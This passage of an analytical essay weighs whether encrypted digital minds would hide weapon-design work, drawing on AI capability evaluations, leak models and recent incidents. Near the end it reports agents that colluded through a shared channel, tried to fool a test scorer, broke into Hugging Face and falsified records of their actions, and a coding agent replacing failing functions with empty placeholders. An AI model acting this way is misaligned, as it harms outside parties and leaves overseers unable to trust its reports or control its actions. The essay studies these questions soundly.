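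The trial was also easier than a real project would have been, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials and split the process into separate tasks. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. A closer test would ask experienced virologists to create something new and dangerous with a powerful model, but nobody could responsibly run it.

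### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies have to judge expert users without such a test. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could presumably do this because, unlike the host of an encrypted mind, it can see how customers use its models.

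Anthropic distinguishes two levels of ability with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls such talent "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons".

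Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a different threat at each level. For known weapons, the threat is individuals or small groups with limited resources. For new ones, it is groups with moderate resources, perhaps including experts, that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The company rated the first risk very low but not negligible. It rated the second low but with substantial uncertainty, and called this scenario inherently uncertain.

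Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company says that Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several weaknesses it considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these limit how well the model can substitute for scarce experts. This judgement isn't very secure. Anthropic had said in June that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, and it described its verdict on Mythos 5.1 as somewhat uncertain. MCNAIR's outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold.

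The novices in the trial gained very little, but that doesn't contradict Anthropic's decision to treat its models as able to help with known weapons. The company was judging newer models, and "meaningfully help" is a much weaker claim than saying that a beginner would succeed. Treating a model as having reached a threshold can also be a precaution.

A group can find much of a known weapon's design in old publications or receive it in an encrypted letter, so a mind mainly adds advice about carrying it out. For a new weapon, some mind must produce the design before anyone can send it. If Anthropic is right that expert talent is the limiting factor, an encrypted mind with that talent would remove the main obstacle without anyone noticing. But the group could still fail in the laboratory if Ouagrham-Gormley is right that talent is one obstacle among several.

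### When the design is a program

Once a cyberattack is designed, there is very little left to build. An attacker finds a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets outsiders do something they shouldn't, and writes an exploit, software that takes advantage of the flaw. The exploit is the weapon, and it can be copied for free and run on an ordinary computer.

AI models have become very good at the first part of this work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. These are the developer's own figures, and the models might have read about some of the flaws during training. More worryingly, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model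 it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. A hidden mind somewhat better than everyone else's might likewise find flaws that defenders didn't know they had.

A complete attack requires more than one flaw. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported results on a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. So the results show that a model can put a long attack together, but not that it would succeed against a well-defended company.

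On September 1, 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. As defined in 2025, that level covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI made this judgement about its own product. Other developers' models may be less capable, and Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

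A cyber weapon still has limits that a bomb doesn't. It works only against systems that have the flaw it exploits, and defenders can usually fix that flaw once they learn of it. The same models help them find and fix flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. An attacker trying to shut down a power station may also need to know how that station works, and its operators can often repair the damage. So even if the finished program is nearly all of the weapon, it may do much less harm than a pathogen would.

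### Where physical steps still give warning

The table below applies the model to four kinds of weapon. The numbers are invented, but their rough order reflects the evidence so far.

| Kind of weapon | Chance of getting a design without the mind (d) | Chance of completing the rest (r) | Chance of an attack without the mind | Chance once the mind has finished the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic nuclear bomb | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
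| Known chemical or biological weapon | 90% | 2% | 1.8% | 2% |
| Cyberattack on a vital system | 5% | 60% | 3% | 60% |
| New pathogen | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% | 2% |

For a basic nuclear bomb, it matters little whether encryption hides a message or a mind. The mind doubles the chance of an attack, but the chance stays very small, and a group that tries to get fissile material could be noticed at many points. This would change if a mind found a way to produce the material in a small workshop.

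With known chemical and biological weapons, too, most of the danger comes after the design. The physical steps can give warning, but somebody has to act on it. In 1993 neighbours complained to the authorities about a foul smell from the building where Aum was spraying anthrax. By the end of 1994 the police had found traces linked to sarin near the cult's compound, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day. The subway attack came on March 20, 1995, two days before a planned police raid, so faster action could have stopped it without anyone reading a cult member's mind.

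The security case for reading encrypted minds is strongest for cyberattacks. Once a mind has designed the attack, most of the danger is present, and there are no materials to track or laboratories to police. The first sign may be traffic on the target's network, after the attack has begun. An overseer who could read the mind might get days or weeks of warning. This difference between a message and a mind determines how early the warning comes, but whether it justifies reading minds also depends on how much harm the attack would do and how quickly the defenders could recover.

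A new pathogen is the hardest case to judge. In the table, the mind makes an attack a thousand times as likely, because hardly anyone could have designed the weapon without it, yet the group still fails 98% of the time. Whether a 2% chance of success is tolerable depends on how many people the pathogen could kill. The physical steps might also give little warning, since a small laboratory making the pathogen could look much like one doing ordinary research. If those steps were also cheap and easy, the design would be close to Nielsen's recipe for ruin.

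But the damage that even a recipe for ruin can do depends on the world around it. Nielsen points out that a pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. Societies can therefore lower r for designs they have never seen. Nielsen compares this to fire. As of 2014, the US was spending more than $300 billion a year on safer materials, alarms and other precautions instead of trying to make matches safe. Air filters in buildings could give similar protection against many pathogens, but installing them everywhere would take years, and a mind might finish its design first.

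## Scale and speed: how much work a hidden mind could do

How soon a hidden mind could design a weapon depends on how many copies of it are running and how fast they think. One encrypted mind at human speed is in much the same position as a physicist working privately with a notebook. The security case requires a hidden group of minds that is much larger or faster than that, and encryption may require too much computation to allow one.

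### Copying and subjective time

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes ways digital minds could get far more than humans out of the same resources. The paper is about how much such minds could claim from society and doesn't discuss weapons, but two of its points apply directly to a hidden design team.

Anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and quickly. A human takes nine months to be born and about 25 more years to become a physicist, but a copy of a digital physicist is a physicist from the start. A population of digital minds could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as a human population does in centuries, until a shortage of hardware or something else stopped it.

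The second concerns subjective time, the amount of thinking a mind gets through. Processors cycle millions of times faster than human neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom infer that, with enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thought takes less than nine hours. The hardware condition is important because a brain's neurons all work at once, and the processors would have to do the work of all of them.

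Running a mind faster therefore costs more money. The economist Robin Hanson expects the cost to be nearly proportional at first, so that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice the hardware. Near the limits of the technology, each further increase in speed would cost more. Below those limits, an owner whose hardware runs ten copies at human speed could instead run one copy at ten times human speed.

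### The person-year calculation

A person-year is the work one person does in a year. Suppose an owner has hardware that can run 10,000 copies of a mind at ten times human speed. Together they do 100,000 person-years of work every year. If encryption multiplies the computing needed for each thought by k, then on the same hardware:

hidden work per year = (copies × speed) / k

This calculation is a reconstruction, and the size of the owner's hardware is invented.

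| Slowdown from encryption (k) | Person-years of hidden work per year |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

Christiano's guesses for the slowdown ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10,000, so this owner might have the hidden equivalent of anywhere from ten to 50,000 people. Dividing 100,000 by the size of a human team gives the slowdown at which the hidden group would shrink to that size. For a team of a hundred, that slowdown is 1,000.

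The Nth Country physicists put three person-years into their bomb design, which ten people could in principle match in under four months. Much of the work consists of steps that can't start until earlier ones are finished, so 100,000 people couldn't do it in 16 minutes, as the formula implies they could without encryption. Three person-years of such sequential work would take one copy at ten times human speed nearly four months, however many other copies were available to help.

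METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, makes a similar distinction on the page where it publishes its tests, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task, in METR's sense, is one that can't be split up so easily, such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

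So it matters how encryption slows a mind down. With the same slowdown of 1,000, the same hardware could run ten copies at ten times human speed if the owner can spread the extra computing over many processors. If the extra operations have to happen one after another, the owner gets 10,000 copies at a hundredth of human speed, and each needs 100 days for a day's thought. Both groups do 100 person-years of work a year. The slow group could sift through a long list of chemicals, but a problem that takes a person two years of connected thought would take it two centuries. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano gives some reason to expect the first case. He thinks simulating a brain probably involves fairly short chains of operations that have to happen one after another.

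The owner's hardware matters as much as the slowdown. The next table gives the hidden work per year for three owners.

| Minds the hardware could run at human speed without encryption | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 1,000 | Slowdown of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |

At a 1,000-fold slowdown, the smallest owner can hide the work of one person, and the largest can hide the work of a big weapons laboratory's staff. Computing has also become much cheaper over the years, which helps the owner. If its price halved every two years, for instance, a fixed budget would buy about 1,000 times as much computing after twenty years, enough to offset the slowdown.

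How much more a hidden mind can do than a hidden message therefore depends on how much encryption slows the mind down. If it slows it by a factor of 2, security advocates are right that nothing in the history of encrypted messages resembles a hidden mind. If it slows it by a factor of 10,000 and the owner's hardware is ordinary, an encrypted mind conceals about as much thinking as a few people in a locked room, which societies already tolerate. Privacy advocates want encryption to become efficient enough for ordinary digital people to afford, but every improvement that helped those people would also increase the work a hidden group could do.

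### What present AI systems can do

The calculation treats each copy as equal to a person, but current AI systems are far better than people at some work and far worse at other work. None of the systems described here ran encrypted.

The best-known measure of how much work AI systems can do is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled professionals carry out tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

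A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long it works alone. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 12-hour figure is also very rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Although she works at METR, she doesn't take the number literally, because the tests include few very long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

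Doubling the horizon also doesn't mean doubling the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. It would therefore be a mistake to use a time horizon as the number of workers in the person-year formula.

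Extra copies may also add less than expected. An agent using GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would help mainly with the mixed group. METR makes only six attempts at each task, so ten thousand copies might occasionally succeed where six failed, but the owner would have to recognise the one good answer among thousands of bad ones.

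That is easier in software than in most fields, because a computer can check whether a program works. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, but someone designing a new pathogen would need this kind of judgement to decide which idea was worth months of work.

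Figures from inside AI companies suggest that real work is harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, compared with 23% and 13% in March. Success rates varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

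The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while on METR's chart Mythos Preview reaches 80% at about four hours. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He seems right that METR's tests overstate the models' abilities, though a hidden group that could tolerate many failures would care less about an 80% success rate than a company does.

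### Half a million lines in 11 days

One project from May 2026 gives a better idea of what many copies can do together. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and wrote it mainly in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

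He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At times 64 copies of Claude worked at once, in 16 groups of four. In each group, one copy wrote a change, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and the fourth applied the corrections. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. When the first complete version produced about 16,000 errors, the program divided them among the 64 copies.

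About two minutes into the full run, some copies also used commands that disturbed the others' unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in a good result. But Willison (2026) found the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his own computer and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. The speed seems real, at least for this sort of job. Translation is unusually easy to divide because each file has an original to follow. Bun also came with tests containing about a million checks, and nobody has tests like that for a weapon that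 doesn't exist yet.

A year is about 33 times as long as 11 days, so if encryption had slowed the whole project by a factor of 33, Claude would have lost its entire lead over the human team. With a twofold slowdown, the work would have taken 22 days. With the 100- to 1,000-fold slowdown that Christiano guesses for homomorphic encryption, it would have taken 3 to 30 years.

### Why a key might come too late

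Clipper gave investigators access only after they suspected someone and had legal authority for a wiretap. That can work against people who plan a crime over several months, because they keep talking while the police prepare. Security advocates can argue that a fast mind doesn't leave enough time. If it finishes a design in days, investigators who get the key a month later recover evidence of work that is already done. This argument and the replies to it are reconstructions.

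Even if the keys were released in two hours, as Clipper's designers hoped, a mind running at a thousand times human speed would get through 83 days of thought in that time.

What matters for prevention, though, is the length of the whole project. A key can prevent an attack only if

time to suspect, obtain the key and understand the contents < time to design + time to build and deliver

Suppose that an overseer is ready to act 120 days after a project begins. The other numbers in this table are invented too.

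| Project | Design | Building and delivery | Total | Overseer acts in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, human team | 300 days | 1 day | 301 days | Yes |
| Cyberattack, fast mind | 3 days | 1 day | 4 days | No |
| New pathogen, human team | 600 days | 200 days | 800 days | Yes |
| New pathogen, fast mind | 6 days | 200 days | 206 days | Yes |

Making the mind faster changes the answer for the cyberattack but not for the pathogen, because the people in the laboratory still work at human speed. But the overseer's 120 days may be too optimistic for the pathogen. A human team gives people reasons to suspect it while it is still designing, for example by recruiting specialists or asking colleagues odd questions. A hidden mind might give none until its owners began to build. If the 120 days started only then, the overseer would still act 80 days before the attack.

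A key can still be useful after an attack. After a cyberattack, defenders could learn from the mind's memories which flaw it used, what other targets it had chosen and who else had the program. They could then prevent a second attack. After the release of a pathogen, the original design might save them some time in developing a vaccine.

The argument from speed is also a problem for security advocates, because it counts against key escrow. If access after suspicion comes too late, they need general monitoring that starts before anyone is suspected. A checker inside the controller could keep up with a fast mind, but humans would have to investigate its many false alarms at human speed.

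A paused mind makes no progress, however fast it was running, so an overseer who paused it could wait weeks for a judge to rule. But someone would first need a reason to pause it.

A group that did 100,000 person-years of work a year would produce far more than human investigators could read, so the overseer would need fast digital minds of its own. Even if reading took a hundredth of the effort of the original thinking, reading one year of the group's work would take 1,000 person-years.

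### Defenders and experiments

Defenders can use fast minds too, and they needn't encrypt them. If encryption slows a mind by a factor of 1,000, defenders would get a thousand times as much thinking as the hidden group from the same hardware. The Bun project was partly defensive. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and Sumner wanted to get rid of the crashes and leaks that result from mistakes. Attackers often exploit such mistakes. In the safe part of Rust, many of them stop the program from compiling, so the programmer has to fix them before it will run.

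Being 1,000 times faster would help defenders less than it might seem. An attacker may need only one flaw, whereas defenders have to find as many as they can and then persuade everyone to install the fixes. Hospitals and power companies often take months to install them, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that much. An overhead of 1,000 would still seriously handicap the attacker, but an overhead of 2 would hardly matter.

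Experiments also limit what faster thinking can achieve. Suppose a weapon project takes a human team 1,000 days, with 600 spent thinking and 400 spent waiting for experiments. Minds that think ten times as fast would finish in 460 days. Minds that think a thousand times as fast would still need about 401, because the experiments take 400 days however fast the minds think. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can be done.

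Some evidence of this comes from AI research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

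These figures are uncertain, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's researchers also used AI mainly as an assistant, so the humans may have caused some of the delay. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though METR wasn't confident about this. But AI research experiments run on computers, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, which could make the limit much tighter for a pathogen.

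A better mind might need fewer experiments, because it could choose them more carefully and learn more from each. In the example, a mind that needed only 40 days of experiments instead of 400 would finish in little more than 40 days. The number of experiments it could avoid probably differs a lot between fields. Thermonuclear weapons, for example, might still need a test, as the Livermore physicists thought.

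The need for experiments slows the design of a cyberattack much less, because the attacker can test it on a copy of the target's software. The home in *Secure homes for digital people* includes computers that its occupant can use for anything, so an encrypted mind could test an exploit there thousands of times, out of sight, before sending anything out. Encryption would slow these tests too, and at a slowdown of 1,000, a ten-minute test would take about a week.

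## Autonomy and concentration: one agent in place of a group

Privacy advocates in the crypto wars had a good answer to officials who feared "going dark", or losing access to evidence because of encryption. The police would lose the content of some messages, but they would still have informers, evidence of suspects' purchases and travel, and records of who had contacted whom. Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad argued in 2011 that mobile phones and commercial databases had improved these sources so much that investigators were in a golden age. But much of this evidence exists only because plots usually have several members. An encrypted mind that could do all the members' work would leave far less of it.

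### What a group gives away

Suppose a group wants to develop a weapon and needs a chemist, an engineer and someone who understands ventilation systems. Somebody has to recruit them, and anyone who refuses can go to the police. The members then have to talk to each other, and even if nobody can read their messages, the phone company can see that the chemist has started calling the engineer every night. Members may also quarrel, lose their nerve or get arrested for something else, which gives them a reason to inform on the others.

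The table compares this group with one encrypted mind that has all the same skills. The comparison is a reconstruction.

| Trace | Group of human specialists | One encrypted mind |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Candidates can refuse and report the offer | No designers to recruit |
| Contact records | Calls and messages link the members | No contacts needed for the design |
| Informers | Police can persuade a member to talk, or plant one | Only the owner or the mind itself could talk |
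| Travel | Members meet and fetch supplies | Only the people who build the weapon travel |
| Purchases | Materials and equipment | Materials and equipment, plus compute |

A mind's compute bill doesn't help much to detect weapons work, because a mind that designs a weapon may use the same amount of compute as one that checks a company's accounts. Its reading habits might not help either. A person who requests odd articles from a library may attract attention, but a mind could keep a copy of the scientific literature inside its encrypted home.

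People who act alone already pose this problem on a small scale. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. The FBI identified him only after newspapers published his long essay and his brother recognised the ideas in it. He had no accomplices who could betray him, but he had only one person's skills, and his bombs were small. Security advocates fear that an encrypted mind could act alone with the skills of a whole laboratory.

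### How secrets leak

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on the risk that members of a group will talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked Moon landing, for example, would have involved too many people to stay secret. He assumed that members generally try to keep the secret, that they leak independently of one another, and that one leak exposes everything. For a group whose size stays the same, his formula is

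L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the chance that the secret gets out within t years, N is the number of members, and p is the chance that any one member gives it away in a year. The term in the inner brackets, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one member gives it away in a given year. The exponential converts this yearly chance into the chance over all t years.

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the NSA's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. The NSA had about 30,000 staff and kept its secret for roughly six years, which gives a p of 4.09 × 10^−6, or about four in a million. The FBI case involved about 500 people over six years and gives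 2.45 × 10^−4, about 60 times as high. Grimes used the lower figure to favor the conspirators.

His formula gives these chances of a leak within five years:

| Members | At the lower rate | At the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

The results support the security side less than one might expect. At the lower rate, a hundred people would almost certainly keep their secret for five years, so replacing them with one mind would hardly matter. At the higher rate, replacing them would remove an 11% chance of exposure. The largest difference is between one mind and a conspiracy of 100,000, but no terrorist group has involved that many people in a plot.

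The model also covers only leaks by insiders. Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, which includes most police work using purchases, contact records and planted informers. A real plot by ten people is therefore probably much easier to discover than his formula implies.

The original paper contained a mathematical error. When members died or left, its curves for the chance of exposure rose and then fell, even though a leaked secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time as the membership changes, so that the curves never fall. The results for groups of constant size stayed the same. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected version but counted time in weeks instead of years, which changes the results for very large groups. For 100,000 members over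 five years, the yearly formula gives an 81% chance of exposure, while the same rate counted weekly gives about 87%.

In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one reader also argued that without the flawed equations only a standard probability curve remained, and that the values Grimes had put into it were "completely unsupportable". The second complaint is more serious, because three secrets that came out are poor evidence about secrets that didn't, and nobody knows how many of those there are. Leaving them out could make his estimate of p too high. Grimes also counted the NSA's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme, and this could make the estimate too low. We can't tell which mistake is bigger, so the numbers are best taken as an illustration of how risk grows with membership.

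The assumption that members leak independently is especially doubtful for digital minds. Unlike a hundred thousand people, who have different consciences, grudges and families, a hundred thousand copies of one mind start with the same values and memories, so whatever keeps one copy quiet may keep them all quiet. An owner might then get the work of a huge staff with little more risk of a leak than from a single employee. But an argument that persuaded one copy to confess might also persuade thousands. This point about copies is a reconstruction.

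### Taking power without helpers

Members of a group can also refuse to take part. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. People who seize power illegally have always needed others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader might need hardly anyone. The paper warns about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

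They write about political power, not weapon design, but the same change would affect a weapons project. When a plot involves fewer people, there are fewer who might refuse and fewer witnesses. They recommend that developers audit AI systems for secret loyalties. If a system were encrypted before its first audit, an auditor could test its behavior but couldn't look inside it for such a loyalty.

Privacy advocates can cite the same work. Heads of government and leaders of AI companies are the people best placed to carry out such a coup, and they are also the most likely overseers. An overseer who could read every mind would know in advance which ones planned to resist. Encryption might therefore protect the minds that would refuse to join a coup, even though it might also hide the planners.

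### From a warrant to general monitoring

An officer who wants a warrant has to give a judge some reason for suspicion, such as an informer's tip or a strange purchase. If an encrypted mind designs a weapon without leaving any such trace, the officer can't get a warrant to use the escrowed key until the weapon appears.

Access after suspicion can only prevent plots that someone suspects in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of plots by human groups arouse suspicion before the attack, but only 2% of plots by a single hidden mind do. Even perfect key escrow would then miss 40% of the first kind and 98% of the second. To catch the rest, an overseer would have to monitor minds that nobody suspected. If the security argument is sound, it therefore supports general monitoring, which goes much further than key escrow. This step and the replies to it are reconstructions.

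Privacy advocates can treat this as a refutation. Clipper's defenders could say they were only preserving an existing power, because the police had tapped telephones for decades, but no government has ever been able to check everyone's thoughts. Courts have sometimes objected to much milder general monitoring. In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's contacts and locations, though not what they said, partly because it covered people with no apparent link to serious crime.

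Security advocates can accept the conclusion and argue that inspection without suspicion is normal for dangerous activities. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check the uranium at power stations even when nobody has accused the operators of anything. In 1967 the US Supreme Court held that city inspectors usually need a warrant to enter a home without the occupant's consent, but can get one for a routine safety inspection of an area without evidence about the particular house. Running a large unreadable mind could be treated similarly.

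These inspectors look at uranium and wiring, not at what the operator or householder is thinking, which weakens the comparison. Limited inspection would make the two cases more alike, but investigators would need evidence from outside the mind to recognise false alarms. If a lone mind leaves no such evidence, they would have to either open innocent minds or let a flagged designer go.

General monitoring can also be done without monitoring minds. Whatever the source of a threat, companies could screen every order for synthetic DNA, and hospitals could test for unusual diseases. These checks would do little against a cyberattack, so the case for monitoring minds remains strongest against that threat.

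### What humans still did in the 2025 espionage campaign

Cyberattacks also provide the best evidence about how far AI can replace a group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

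Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. Humans chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, and decided what stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and a human spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

So AI had replaced much of the labour but not the people who wanted the attack. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers later passed their access to other teams, which suggests a fairly large organisation. Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, so humans had to check its claims, which would still require at least one person who understood hacking.

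These are Anthropic's own estimates, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that cybersecurity critics were sceptical. The percentages also measure effort, not importance. An attack requires choosing a target, even though that may take only a minute.

The hackers used Anthropic's AI service, so the campaign left a kind of trace that a human team wouldn't have left. Anthropic noticed the sustained activity, spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts and warned victims. An encrypted mind would have hidden its work from the company hosting it, but the targets could still have noticed the attack's speed. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, far faster than a human can work.

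### The Hugging Face attack

Humans directed the AI in the 2025 campaign, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which Coin Center names as the model responsible, accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. Nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model.

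OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit known flaws in software, and had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a shared part of OpenAI's systems where they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. They were trying to fool the program that scored the test. When some found a way into Hugging Face, where they were looking for clues about the scoring, about 700 joined the attack.

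This plot had no human members, but it was hardly the work of a single agent. The copies had similar abilities, but each had its own task and knew only what it had seen or read, so they had to ask questions, divide up the work and report results. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had at some point received work traceable to it. The agents also got in each other's way. One accidentally impersonated another, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them.

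A large hidden project might need a similar amount of communication, which weakens the idea that many copies of one mind leave no more trace than one person. An overseer could notice the volume of traffic without reading the messages. On July 4, before this test began, heavy use by other agents had crashed one of OpenAI's shared systems and prompted a security investigation. But if all the copies ran inside one encrypted system, the host might see only that the computer was busy.

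Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct what happened because they could read the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. From these they could work out which agent had started each project and why others had joined. In Hugging Face's logs, investigators could see a break-in, but not that the intruders were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored. If the agents had been encrypted, investigators would have lost the transcripts and probably the messages.

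Even with the records, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing, mostly to have other AI agents read the transcripts. Those agents made mistakes, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some had lied. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though the cases they found were small and obvious tests. An overseer with a key to a mind might likewise find records that the mind had altered.

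Privacy advocates can also point out that being able to read the agents didn't prevent the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, two days after hundreds of them had joined in. OpenAI says it didn't work out until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Readable minds help prevent an attack only if somebody is reading them at the time, which again points to general monitoring.

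### A mind can refuse

Unlike a message, which can't object to what it says, a mind can refuse to design a weapon, and it can tell someone that its owner asked for one. This favours the privacy side, because a hidden mind might be a witness as well as a weapon designer.

Both cases provide some evidence of refusal. In 2025 the hackers had to lie to Claude about who they were and what the work was for, because Anthropic had trained it to avoid causing harm. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent concluded that others were doing something malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that proposed it obeyed.

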